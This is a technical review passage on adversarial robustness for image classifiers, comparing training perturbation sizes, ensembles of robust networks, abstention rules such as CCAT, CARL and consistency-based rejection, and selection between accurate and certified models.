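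Both top models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified networks that others had already trained. It froze the weights and replaced any internal value close to its average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. The replacement has no gradient near the average, so an attack designed to account for this might undo part of the gain.

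The leaderboard includes no models from after 2024, and robust accuracy on ImageNet can exceed the figure it lists. Researchers who trained very large networks on web-scale image datasets have reported robust accuracy 11.4 percentage points above an earlier record.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of ε. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet networks, all trained at 4/255. The weakest, ResNet-101, has 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy. The strongest, Swin-L, has 79.7% and 62.3%, but it also had a longer training schedule and about 4.4 times as many parameters. A pool of four ResNet-101s would be nearly as large as one Swin-L, so a fair test should compare the pool with a single model of the same total size.

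### Choosing the values of ε

A builder first has to choose the largest attack the system should withstand. Sridhar and colleagues recommend what they call overdesigning, which means training networks at increasing values of ε above that size until the error under attack on held-out images starts to rise. The builder then keeps the last network before the rise.

Their table also gives a rough idea of how many models are worth training. If the system always knew the attack ε and used the best network available for it, the best single network, trained at 10, would average 58.8% accuracy over the six attack sizes. The best pair, trained at 6 and 12, would average 60.2%, the best three 60.6%, and all seven 60.8%. Even with perfect knowledge of the attack ε, using all seven networks gains only two points over using the best one, and adding a second network accounts for most of that gain.

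The gain is larger at small perturbation sizes. Under an attack of size 2, the pair beats the single network by 5.4 points. On clean pictures, a properly trained ordinary network would beat the network trained at 10 by about 12 points. On these figures, a sensible pool would have one ordinary or nearly ordinary network and one or two robust ones. But the ordinary network gets almost every attacked picture wrong, so sending attacked pictures to it by mistake would greatly reduce accuracy.

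Training at the larger sizes can also fail outright. Fast methods save time by replacing the several gradient steps of PGD training with one or a few, but they risk catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but not a stronger one. In *SORA*'s comparison, MultiGrad had 36.65% accuracy under attack at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255, although its clean accuracy was still about 75%. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) proposes a different training loss, whose benefit shrinks as ε grows. A recipe that works at 8/255 therefore needs checking at every other ε in the pool.

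Building a pool by fine-tuning may take less compute than training each model from scratch. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) initially trains a network for 100 passes through the data and adapts it to a new attack in 10. Some of its experiments adapt a network from 8/255 to 12/255. The usual drawback is that the network loses some of its resistance to the earlier attack. This matters less in a pool, which can also keep the earlier copy, but copies that start from the same weights probably make many of the same mistakes.

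### One model for several sizes

A single network can also train on several perturbation sizes at once. Dai and colleagues describe three ways to train against a set of attacks: average the losses from all of them, use only the worst loss for each picture, or pick one attack at random for each batch. For sizes ε₁ to ε_K in the same norm, the first method looks for

min over θ of E[ (1/K) Σₖ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ εₖ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

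Choosing a size at random gives the same objective on average and needs only one attack per picture. Using the worst loss across sizes has no advantage here, because every perturbation permitted at size 4 is also permitted at size 8. If the attack always found the worst perturbation, using the worst loss would be the same as training at the largest ε alone.

In *Robust Ensemble Morph Detection with Domain Generalization*, Kashiani, Sami and colleagues (2022) trained a system to detect passport photographs blended from two faces. They trained it with perturbations of both 2/255 and 4/255 to balance robustness against accuracy on unperturbed images.

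Per-example training gives each training image its own perturbation limit, ε, so images that are hard to classify can have a different limit from easy ones. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that this improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.06% for ResNet-18 and 4.49% for a WideResNet, at the same robustness. The network was slightly worse under small attacks than one trained at a fixed ε of 2, but it beat every fixed-ε network in the comparison under larger attacks. This weakens the case for the pool proposal, since a single network provided most of the benefit expected from a pool without needing a deferral rule.

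A better training recipe for large perturbations can have a similar effect. The WideResNet-34-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) has a clean accuracy of 85.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.04% at 8/255 and 26.57% at 16/255. The N-FGSM network trained at 16/255 has a similar accuracy at that size, under a weaker attack, but only 61.20% on clean images. The architectures differ, so the recipe may not explain the whole difference. Still, how much clean accuracy a pool has to recover depends heavily on how well its robust models were trained.

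A third option is to make ε an input to the network. Training would vary this input along with the size of the attack, so that one set of weights could do the job of a pool of models. This would save storage and probably training time, but the system would still need a way to choose ε for each image at run time.

### Averaging several robust models

An ensemble runs all its models on every image and averages their outputs, so it doesn't have to select a model for each image. *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (Saligrama and Leclerc, 2020) argues that models trained at a small ε can withstand much larger attacks when their outputs are averaged. If so, an ensemble could be trained at a small ε and keep the better clean accuracy that comes with it.

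Part of the argument is a proof. Let f₁ to f_K be models trained at the same ε from different random starting weights, and suppose the loss is convex in the model's output, as the usual training losses are. Then

max over δ of L(average of fⱼ(x + δ), y) ≤ average over j of max over δ of L(fⱼ(x + δ), y)

The worst-case loss of an ensemble that averages its models' outputs is no higher than the average worst-case loss of its members. For any fixed perturbation, the loss of the averaged output is at most the average of the models' losses, by Jensen's inequality. An attacker who must use the same perturbation against every model can't raise that average more than one who can choose a separate perturbation for each.

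The inequality applies to loss, not accuracy, and it does not determine how much an ensemble gains. In particular, it does not establish that models trained at a small ε can match one trained at a large ε. Saligrama and Leclerc base that claim on experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2-bounded PGD attacks. The fourth row of the table was added for this report and is calculated from the first three.

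| System | Clean | Attack ε = 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.64% | 13.5% | 2.57% | 0.44% |
| One network, training ε = 0.22 | 92.86% | 81.24% | 71.71% | 59.47% |
| One network, training ε = 0.5 | 88.30% | 81.31% | 78.11% | 68.73% |
| Best of these three, if the attack ε were known | 94.64% | 81.31% | 78.11% | 68.73% |
| Average of eight networks, training ε = 0.22 | 93.95% | 83.95% | 78.92% | 68.79% |

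Under the largest attack, the ensemble of eight networks matches the single network trained at ε = 0.5, and on clean images it is 5.65 points more accurate. Saligrama and Leclerc report this gain as 6.4%, which is relative to the single network's 88.30%. Under every attack, the ensemble also does at least as well as a three-model pool that is given the attack's ε, and it is only 0.7 points less accurate on clean images.

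Saligrama and Leclerc found the same pattern at other sizes. Eight networks trained at 0.3 were equivalent to one trained at 0.67, and eight trained at 0.5 to one trained at 0.88. The advantage shrinks from a factor of about 2.3 to about 1.8 as ε grows. Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. When all networks were trained and attacked at 0.5, accuracy was 68.73% for one network, 71.19% for two, 72.53% for four, 73.08% for eight and 73.37% for sixteen.

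The robust accuracies may be too high, because the results are the best configurations from five runs and the attack was PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack. Running eight networks also takes eight times as much computation per image as running one, while a pool that defers directly to one model might run little more than that model. Even so, a new deferral rule ought to beat a plain average of the same number of networks, which is a harder test than beating one of them.

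### Why the right model cannot be looked up

As Saligrama and Leclerc point out, it is unknown whether a model is under attack or how strong the attack is. There is no original picture to compare the input with, so the system can't choose a model by looking up the attack ε in a table.

An input can also be close to one clean picture and far from another. Suppose an input lies 2/255 from a photograph of a cat and 10/255 from a photograph of a dog. If it came from the cat, the perturbation is small, and a model trained at a small ε is probably the best choice. If it came from the dog, only a model trained at a large ε has much chance of classifying it correctly. The input is identical in both cases, so any fixed rule must choose the same model and return the same label, which is wrong in at least one case.

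Exact collisions like this are probably rare at the usual perturbation sizes. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in real image datasets lie well apart, so the input usually does contain enough information to identify the right class. But using that information would mean working out which clean images could have produced the input, which is about as hard as classifying it robustly. A system could train another network to estimate the perturbation size, but the attacker could try to fool that network too. The attacker can also use less than the full attack ε, so knowing this limit would not reveal the size of a particular perturbation.

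### How much the models' errors should overlap

The value of choosing well between models depends on whether they fail on the same pictures. Suppose two models each withstand the attack on 60 of 100 pictures, meaning that no permitted perturbation of those pictures makes that model err. Let b be the number of pictures on which both models withstand the attack. Adding 60 and 60 counts these pictures twice, so at least one model withstands the attack on 120 − b pictures. This total cannot exceed 100, so b is at least 20. It is at most 60 because each model withstands the attack on only 60 pictures.

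A perfect chooser picks a model that gives the right answer whenever there is one. It succeeds on at least 120 − b pictures. This is 60 if the models withstand the attack on the same pictures, and 100 if those pictures overlap as little as possible. The chooser may do slightly better than 120 − b, because on a picture that neither model fully withstands, each perturbation might fool only one of them.

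Now suppose the attacker can make the system choose either model. If only one model withstands attacks on a picture, the attacker perturbs the picture to fool the other model and makes the system choose it. The system is sure to withstand attacks only on the b pictures where both models do.

| Withstood by both | Perfect chooser, at least | Attacker steers the choice | One model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
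| 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 36 (independent failures) | 84 | 36 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Less overlap raises the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount. A real chooser falls between the two extremes. If it picks the right model on a share s of the 120 − 2b pictures that only one model withstands, the system is guaranteed to succeed on b + s(120 − 2b) pictures. This is more than 60 only if s is greater than one half, whatever the overlap. Tossing a coin after the attacker has chosen the perturbation would give an average of 60, so a deferral rule has to choose better than a coin toss while under attack to exceed 60.

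Adding models worsens the worst case. If three models each withstand the attack on 60 pictures, there may be no picture on which all three withstand it. Adding a single ordinary network has nearly the same effect, because it withstands almost no attacks.

A pool therefore needs models that fail on different pictures, and a rule for choosing between them that an attacker cannot easily manipulate. Without such a rule, it is safer if the models fail on mostly the same pictures, but then the pool has little to gain. Accuracy tables do not show how much these failures overlap. In Sridhar and colleagues' results, under an attack of size 8, the network trained at size 4 is right on 41.20% of pictures and the one trained at size 10 on 55.81%. The share of pictures that at least one of them gets right could be anything from 55.81% to 97.01%. To narrow this range, a builder has to record which pictures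 each model gets right.

Reznik and colleagues show that robust models trained at the same ε can still disagree sharply. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of their four networks confidently choose different classes. People mostly agreed with one another about these pictures, but each network's choice matched a person's only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it, about as often as a coin toss would. Since both networks were meant to be confident, a rule that trusted the more confident one would have little basis for choosing between them. The pictures were newly generated, so the experiment does not measure how often a perturbation within 4/255 could cause the same disagreement.

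An attacker can also attack all the models in a pool together, without exploiting their disagreements. Kashiani and colleagues attacked several networks together to create training perturbations, because a perturbation that fools several networks is likely to fool others as well. If one perturbation fools every model in the pool, even a perfect chooser returns a wrong label, and the system can avoid the error only by abstaining.

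## Writing the abstention rule

The decision to abstain has to rest on the picture and the models' outputs alone. Most abstention rules compute a score M(x) for the picture and compare it with a threshold t:

return the predicted class if M(x) ≥ t, and ⊥ otherwise

The builder usually sets the threshold t on held-out clean pictures so that the system declines only a small share, often 1% or 5%, of those the model classifies correctly. Without such a limit, any rule could prevent more errors by declining more pictures.

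Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that the score should predict whether the model is wrong, rather than whether the input was perturbed. An adversarially trained network still classifies more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and rejecting every perturbed input would discard those correct answers.

### A confidence threshold on a robust model

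The simplest score is the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Pang and colleagues tested it on two ResNet-18 networks, with a threshold set to reject at most 5% of correct answers. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the ordinary network was right on 0.22% of all images and 0.18% of those it answered, so the threshold did not help. The threshold raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 53.58% on all images to 57.23% on those it answered. If the threshold rejected exactly 5% of that network's correct answers, it also rejected about 8 of the 46 errors in every hundred images.

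For comparison, they used true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true class. A running system cannot compute this score because it does not have the true label. If it could, accuracy on answered pictures would be 88.75%, and the threshold would stop about 40 of the 46 errors. The network's outputs therefore separate right from wrong answers quite well when the label is known, but confidence captures only a small part of that separation.

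Confidence becomes a much worse score for abstention once the attack exceeds the training ε. Adversarial training pushes the network towards a confident answer everywhere within the training ε but doesn't constrain the output beyond it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set confidence thresholds so that adversarially trained networks rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. They measured the error rate among pictures that the attacker could get past the threshold. On MNIST, with a training ε of 0.3, the error rate was 1.7% at an attack ε of 0.3 and 100% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, with a training ε of 0.03, it rose from 59.9% at 0.03 to 90.3% at 0.06.

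### Training the network to lose confidence

Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows.

1. For half of the batch, search within ε for the perturbation δ that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class. Standard adversarial training looks instead for the perturbation that gives the true class the lowest probability.
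2. Compute a weight λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Train the network to give the true class a probability of λ(δ) + (1 − λ(δ))/K and every other class (1 − λ(δ))/K, where K is the number of classes.
4. Train on the other half of the batch as usual, with clean pictures and ordinary labels.

At the edge of the permitted region, λ is 0 and the target assigns the same probability to every class. Ideally, the network will continue this pattern beyond ε, so that larger perturbations also produce low confidence.

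CCAT also removes a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose the data consist of two pictures exactly ε apart with different labels, and one of them appears 30% of the time. Adversarial training trains the network to give two different confident answers at the same points, and Stutz and colleagues prove that even the best classifier it can produce has a 30% error. With CCAT the error is zero, because the target is an even split between the labels where the two regions meet. This may partly explain CCAT's good clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its clean error with no threshold was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 19.4% for adversarial training.

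But the target falls steeply. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 55% at a perturbation of 0.02 and about 10% at half the training ε. The network roughly followed this target, which largely explains why a perturbation of 0.02 or less was enough to make CCAT abstain on 99.3% of the test digits in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

A second weakness is that CCAT still makes confident errors, which are just harder to find. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, Stutz and colleagues combined 84 runs of seven attacks and measured an error of 39.1% at ε = 0.03, while the best single run found only 23.6%. At 0.06 the error was 53.1%, far below the 88.4% of a network adversarially trained on the same mix of clean and perturbed pictures. Chen and colleagues later used stronger attacks and measured a loss of 0.945 for CCAT at 16/255 (0.063),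 even though abstaining on perturbed pictures carried no penalty. Ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold had a loss of 0.882. CCAT's apparent advantage beyond the training ε had therefore disappeared, although the two groups' measures and thresholds differ slightly.

### Giving the network an extra output

Another option is to add an output for abstaining and let the network learn when to use it. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, call their version Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL). If p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a the probability of the abstention class, one form of the loss is

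−log p_y(x) − λ log( p_y(x + δ) + p_a(x + δ) )

plus a term that discourages the output from changing too quickly. The first part is the usual loss on clean pictures. The second is small whenever the network gives a perturbed picture a high probability of being either the true class or an abstention. A larger λ produces a more cautious network. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that such a network can have a simpler decision boundary, since it can abstain in the space between classes and does not have to wind a boundary through it.

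Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with a rule that needs no special training and abstains when the picture lies within a distance γ of a robust network's decision boundary. Let F(r) be the share of clean pictures that the network misclassifies or that lie within r of the boundary. They prove that the rule abstains on or misclassifies a share F(γ) of clean pictures, and that an attack of size ε can cause a wrong label on at most a share F(ε − γ). The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255.

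| Rule | Clean, correct | Clean, declined | Clean, wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Distance, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Distance, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

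When CARL and the distance rule each decline about 30% of clean pictures, CARL gets more clean pictures right but makes more errors under attack. CARL was tested against six attacks and the distance rule against only one, so the distance rule's errors are probably more underestimated. With either rule, getting errors under attack below 15% means declining almost half of all clean pictures, which few applications could accept. Pang and colleagues found that, with at most 5% of correct answers declined, CARL was right on 51.67% of the attacked pictures it answered, while a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network was right on 57.30%.

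Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, also add a class for pictures the network detects as adversarial, but they train the network with a sound bound on the loss because later attacks had broken most earlier detectors. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces every colour value with the interval it can occupy under the attack and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. This gives a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs for every permitted perturbation. They certify a picture if, throughout this range, either the true class or the detected class scores higher than every wrong class.

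Their training loss, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has three terms. The first is the usual worst-case loss for the true class, and the last is the loss on the clean picture. The middle term is

max over δ of min{ −log q_y(x + δ), −log q_d(x + δ) }

where q_y is the probability of the true class when the detected class is left out, and q_d is the probability of the detected class when the true class is left out. The minimum means that a perturbed picture needs only one of the two acceptable answers.

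Training against this rule's bound lowers accuracy a lot because the intervals widen at every layer, which makes the bound pessimistic. Even the best certified detector in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of only 37% at 8/255. Chen and colleagues tested the same loss with PGD in place of the intervals, which removes the certificate. Their network's loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.533 under every abstention cost they tried, which suggests that the network hardly ever used its extra class.

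### Predicting the true confidence

Since true confidence separates right from wrong answers so well, Pang and colleagues trained a network to predict it. They attached a small second output A(x), between 0 and 1, to the classifier and defined the rectified confidence as

R(x) = c(x) · A(x)

where c(x) is the ordinary confidence. Training pulls R(x) towards the probability of the true class. The ideal A(x) is therefore 1 when the prediction is right, and otherwise the ratio of the true class's probability to the predicted class's.

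When A is accurate, this score provably separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and the system answers only if c(x) > 1/(2 − ξ). For a correct prediction, A(x) is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R(x) is at least c(x)(1 − ξ/2), which is more than one half. For a wrong prediction, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c(x). R(x) is then at most 1 − c(x) + c(x)ξ/2, which equals 1 − c(x)(1 − ξ/2) and is less than one half. A threshold of one half on R(x) would therefore reject every wrong prediction among these pictures and keep every correct one.

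The guarantee depends on an assumption about A that can't be checked while the system is running, because checking the value of ξ for a picture requires the true label. Pang and colleagues also report that only about half of the attacked pictures meet the condition on confidence. For the guarantee to hold against an attacker, A would have to be accurate at every permitted perturbation of the picture, which they compare to training a certified classifier. This fits Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them.

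The measured gains from rectified confidence were small. Under PGD at 8/255, when the model declined at most 5% of correct answers, rectified confidence raised accuracy on answered pictures from 57.30% to 58.21% compared with ordinary confidence. At 16/255, it raised accuracy from 34.77% to 35.32%. Under Chen and colleagues' stronger attacks, rectified confidence did slightly worse than the plain threshold at 8/255, with a loss of 0.512 against 0.500. It did slightly better at 16/255, with a loss of 0.887 against 0.895.

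Pang and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 84.32%, that needs careful interpretation. This is their network's accuracy under AutoAttack on the pictures it answered, compared with 48.62% on all pictures. They point out that AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails to cause an error. The rule then has to separate clean pictures from perturbed ones that may have only just crossed the decision boundary, which is fairly easy. An attacker who knew the rule would keep perturbing the picture until the wrong answer also had a high score.

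### Checking for disagreement nearby

Chen and colleagues' own rule, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), works with any robust network and needs no extra output. It abstains if a small search around the input finds a point that the network labels differently. Given an input x, which may already be perturbed, CPR proceeds as follows.

1. Run the network on x and record the predicted class ŷ.
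2. Starting from x, take m PGD steps of size η, each in the direction that raises the loss for ŷ. After each step, bring the point back to within a distance r of x, called the consistency radius.
3. Run the network on the final point. If the predicted class is still ŷ, return it. Otherwise abstain.

The search uses the predicted class because the true one is unknown, and it has no random start, so the same input always gets the same result. The search approximates both the buffer in Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 and Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule. If PGD finds a different label, the boundary is certainly within r, but PGD can miss one that is within r.

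The builder decides what share of correct answers on clean images the system may decline. This share grows with r, so the builder raises r until the share measured on a held-out clean set reaches that limit. Chen and colleagues allowed 5% on CIFAR-10, which gave r = 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) with ten steps of 0.001, and 1% on MNIST, which gave r = 0.1 with twenty steps of 0.01. The MNIST radius is much larger because the decision boundaries of robust networks lie much farther from digits than from photographs. A larger radius or more steps prevented more wrong labels but also made it easier to force an abstention, and going beyond ten steps changed little.

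The abstention rule needs m forward and m backward passes for every input, plus two forward passes for the predictions. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, each answer with m = 10 steps takes about 32 times as long as a single forward pass.

The table shows the total robust losses on CIFAR-10 for networks trained at ε = 8/255. "Free" means that abstaining on a perturbed picture adds no loss, and "ramp" is the ramp cost with t = 2. TRADES is Zhang and colleagues' variant of adversarial training, which penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean picture and its perturbed copy.

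| Rule | 8/255, free | 8/255, ramp | 16/255, free | 16/255, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Detected class, trained with PGD | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
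| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, CPR | **0.429** | **0.438** | **0.781** | **0.787** |

Chen and colleagues trained each network once and attacked 1,000 test images. The gap of 0.071 between the best version of CPR and the confidence thresholds at 8/255 is therefore 71 images, too many to be explained by chance in the choice of images. The gap of 0.012 between rectified confidence and the thresholds is only 12 images. On SVHN, CPR with TRADES lowered the loss from 0.471 to 0.380 at the training ε, and from 0.874 to 0.813 at twice that ε.

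### Attacks larger than the training ε

At 16/255, twice the training ε, CPR is still the best rule in the table, but its loss is 0.781, so the attacker succeeds on more than three quarters of the pictures. The loss is high because the consistency radius r, which works like the buffer in Theorem 1, offsets only a small part of the attack. If the search always found a nearby disagreement, the loss with free abstention would be no higher than the network's ordinary robust error at the attack ε minus r. On CIFAR-10, r is 1.4/255, so CPR in effect reduces an attack of 8/255 to 6.6/255 and one of 16/255 to 14.6/255, which is still far above the training ε.

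MNIST is the opposite case. The radius is 0.1 and the training ε is 0.3, so CPR in effect reduces an attack of 0.4 to the training ε. CPR on an adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.096 at 0.4, close to the 0.084 that the same kind of network with a confidence threshold had at 0.3. CCAT had a loss of 0.245 at 0.4, and all the other rules had 1.000.

Like any buffer, the radius also makes it easier for an attacker to force abstentions. On MNIST, an attacker limited to 0.3 can cause an abstention or error on about as many digits as an attacker limited to 0.4 could make the network misclassify without the check, and at 0.4 the unchecked network fails on every digit. When Chen and colleagues counted every abstention as an error, robust accuracy at 0.3 was at most 12.3% for CPR with adversarial training and 0.4% for CPR with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, where the radius is small, it was at most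 44.4% and 45.9% at 8/255.

An abstention rule therefore extends a network's range by roughly the rule's radius, and the permitted share of clean abstentions limits that radius. For photographs this extension is small and does not replace a model trained at a larger ε. The WideResNet-34-10 from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* had an accuracy of 26.57% under AutoAttack at 16/255. Its loss was about 0.734 without abstaining, lower than CPR's 0.781. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ and the networks may too, but it suggests that a pool should include a model trained for the largest attack before much work goes into the rule. CPR could then run on that model as well, though Chen and colleagues did not test this combination.

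### Evidential adversarial training

A method from July 2026 goes back to a single cheap score and tries to make training produce a better one. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, have the network return an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class k. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the α_k, the average probability of class k is α_k/S. The system abstains when the entropy of these averages is too high:

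u(x) = −Σₖ (α_k/S) log(α_k/S)

With ten classes, evidence of 90 for "cat" and none for the others gives "cat" a probability of 0.91, and the distribution has an entropy of 0.50. Reducing the evidence for "cat" to 9 lowers its probability to 0.53 and raises the entropy to 1.73, out of a maximum of 2.30.

Training combines two losses. The first fits the evidence to the labels of clean pictures and penalises evidence for wrong classes. For the second, training searches for the perturbation that changes the values log α_k the most and penalises that change. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no log α_k moves by more than ρ, each average probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ), which also limits how much the entropy can change. The proof does not establish how small ρ is for a trained network.

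They compared the method with six others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Within each comparison, all the methods used the same architecture, data augmentation and training budget, with three random seeds. They evaluated the abstention score mainly by the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. This is the share of all pictures that the system answers wrongly, averaged as the system goes from answering nothing to answering everything, so lower is better. A network with an error rate of E has an AUGRC of E/2 if its score is uninformative, and of E²/2 if every error has a more uncertain score than every correct answer. The last column below gives E²/2, calculated from the accuracies. The results are for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with basic augmentation, and both AUGRC columns are in percent.

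| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | AUGRC if the ranking were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32 | 11.70 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26 | 9.75 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27 | 9.60 |
| Evidential training | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70 | 9.95 |

TRADES-AWP adds small perturbations of the network's weights to TRADES, and IKL-AT uses a modified measure of the difference between clean and perturbed outputs. Both are more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but their errors are harder to pick out. Their AUGRC is 1.5 to 1.7 above the best possible value, compared with 0.6 for adversarial training. Sournac and colleagues conclude that choosing a network by robust accuracy alone can lead to a worse abstaining system. The AUGRC of evidential training is 0.75 above its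 best possible value, so it ranks its errors about as well as plain adversarial training, and its advantage over that method comes mainly from higher accuracy.

Evidential training averaged 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52 across four kinds of augmentation and both clean and attacked images. The best earlier method, TRADES-AWP, averaged 70.29% and 7.68. Part of the gain depends on weight perturbations, which both methods use. In tests with one of the augmentations, removing them from evidential training reduced its accuracy from 71.51% to 68.46%, about the same as TRADES-AWP.

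These rankings look surprisingly close to perfect for attacked pictures. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, which probably explains much of this result, as it did for rectified confidence. Neither AutoAttack nor the PGD attacks in the comparison were designed to produce low entropy, so an attacker who knew the rule might do considerably better. Even so, when the thresholds were set so that 5% of answers were wrong, three of the earlier methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked pictures. Sournac and colleagues tested perturbations only up to 8/255, so their results don't cover larger ones.

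### Which rules can also trigger a deferral

An abstention rule estimates whether one model is wrong, while a deferral rule also has to estimate whether another model would be right. None of these scores measures the latter, but they can still indicate when the system should stop relying on the current model. Sournac and colleagues mention handing uncertain inputs to a fallback, but all the experiments above test only abstention.

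Confidence, rectified confidence and entropy are the easiest scores to reuse, because they need almost no extra computation and vary continuously. With two thresholds, the system could answer when the score is good, defer when it is middling and abstain when it is bad. This could work for a robust model under attacks within its training ε. It would fail for an ordinary network, which is as confident in its errors under attack as in its correct answers. For the same reason, a pool that used its most confident member's answer would often choose the ordinary network's wrong answer. Rectified confidence is better for comparing models, because every model's score estimates the same quantity, the probability it gives to the true class. But each model would need its own second output, and an attacker could target those outputs too.

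CCAT looks more useful for deferring than for abstaining. Its clean accuracy is close to an ordinary network's, and although it tends to decline slightly perturbed pictures, this would do little harm if a robust model answered them instead. But its loss of 0.723 with free abstention means that, under a strong attack, CCAT would confidently mislabel most pictures instead of deferring them to the robust model.

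CPR gives a fairly clear yes-or-no signal of whether the current network changes its answer within 1.4/255 of the input. If it does, a network trained at a larger ε may well be stable there, so it is reasonable to pass the picture on. The same check can then run on the second network, but each check adds m steps of computation. CARL's extra class needs no such check, but at its more cautious settings it would pass on 30% to 45% of clean pictures, so the second model would have to be accurate on clean pictures as well as robust.

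Of these signals, only the detected class can carry a guarantee from one model to the next. Suppose the first model is certified to return either the right class or the detected class under every permitted perturbation of a picture, and the second is certified to return the right class under all of them. If the first model defers to the second whenever it returns the detected class, the pair returns the right class under every permitted perturbation, even if the attacker controls which model answers.

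## Combining one accurate and one robust model

The smallest pool pairs an accurate network, trained normally (ε = 0), with a robust one. A system can combine them by selection, where a rule chooses one network to classify each image, or by mixing, where both networks run on every image and the system averages their class probabilities.

### Selection with a certificate

Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, designed a selection system around a certified network. Training a network for certification usually costs clean accuracy, a problem that Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma still describe in 2026. Mueller and colleagues kept an existing accurate network as it was and added a smaller certified network and a selector S, which returns 1 or 0:

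F(x) = S(x) · F_rob(x) + (1 − S(x)) · F_acc(x)

The selector estimates whether the robust network could certify the picture. If so, the robust network classifies it, and otherwise the accurate one does. The selector can be a separate network trained to predict this, or a threshold on the entropy of the robust network's output, so that the robust network handles the pictures it classifies with high confidence and the accurate network handles the rest.

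A certificate for the robust network alone does not protect the system. Suppose the robust network provably labels a picture "cat" under every permitted perturbation, but some perturbation makes the selector return 0. An attacker can use that perturbation to send the picture to the accurate network, which may return any label. To guarantee the system's answer, one must also certify that the selector keeps returning 1, or certify the accurate network. The notes to eth-sri's *ACE* code advise against certifying the accurate network, because it is usually too large and has had no certified training. They suggest initializing the selector with the certified network's weights, which already suit certification.

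On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, Mueller and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system provably labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Newer training methods have raised the certified accuracy of single networks above 62% at this perturbation size, so a pair of models built today could probably reach a higher certified accuracy.

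### Selection with randomized smoothing

The certification methods behind that result work best on small networks. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) extended the design to ImageNet with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common class. The larger the majority, the larger the ℓ2 distance within which the answer cannot change. Their system, ACES, smooths both the selector and the robust network, and handles a picture as follows.

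1. Run the selector and the robust network on 100,000 noisy copies of the picture.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the size of each majority.
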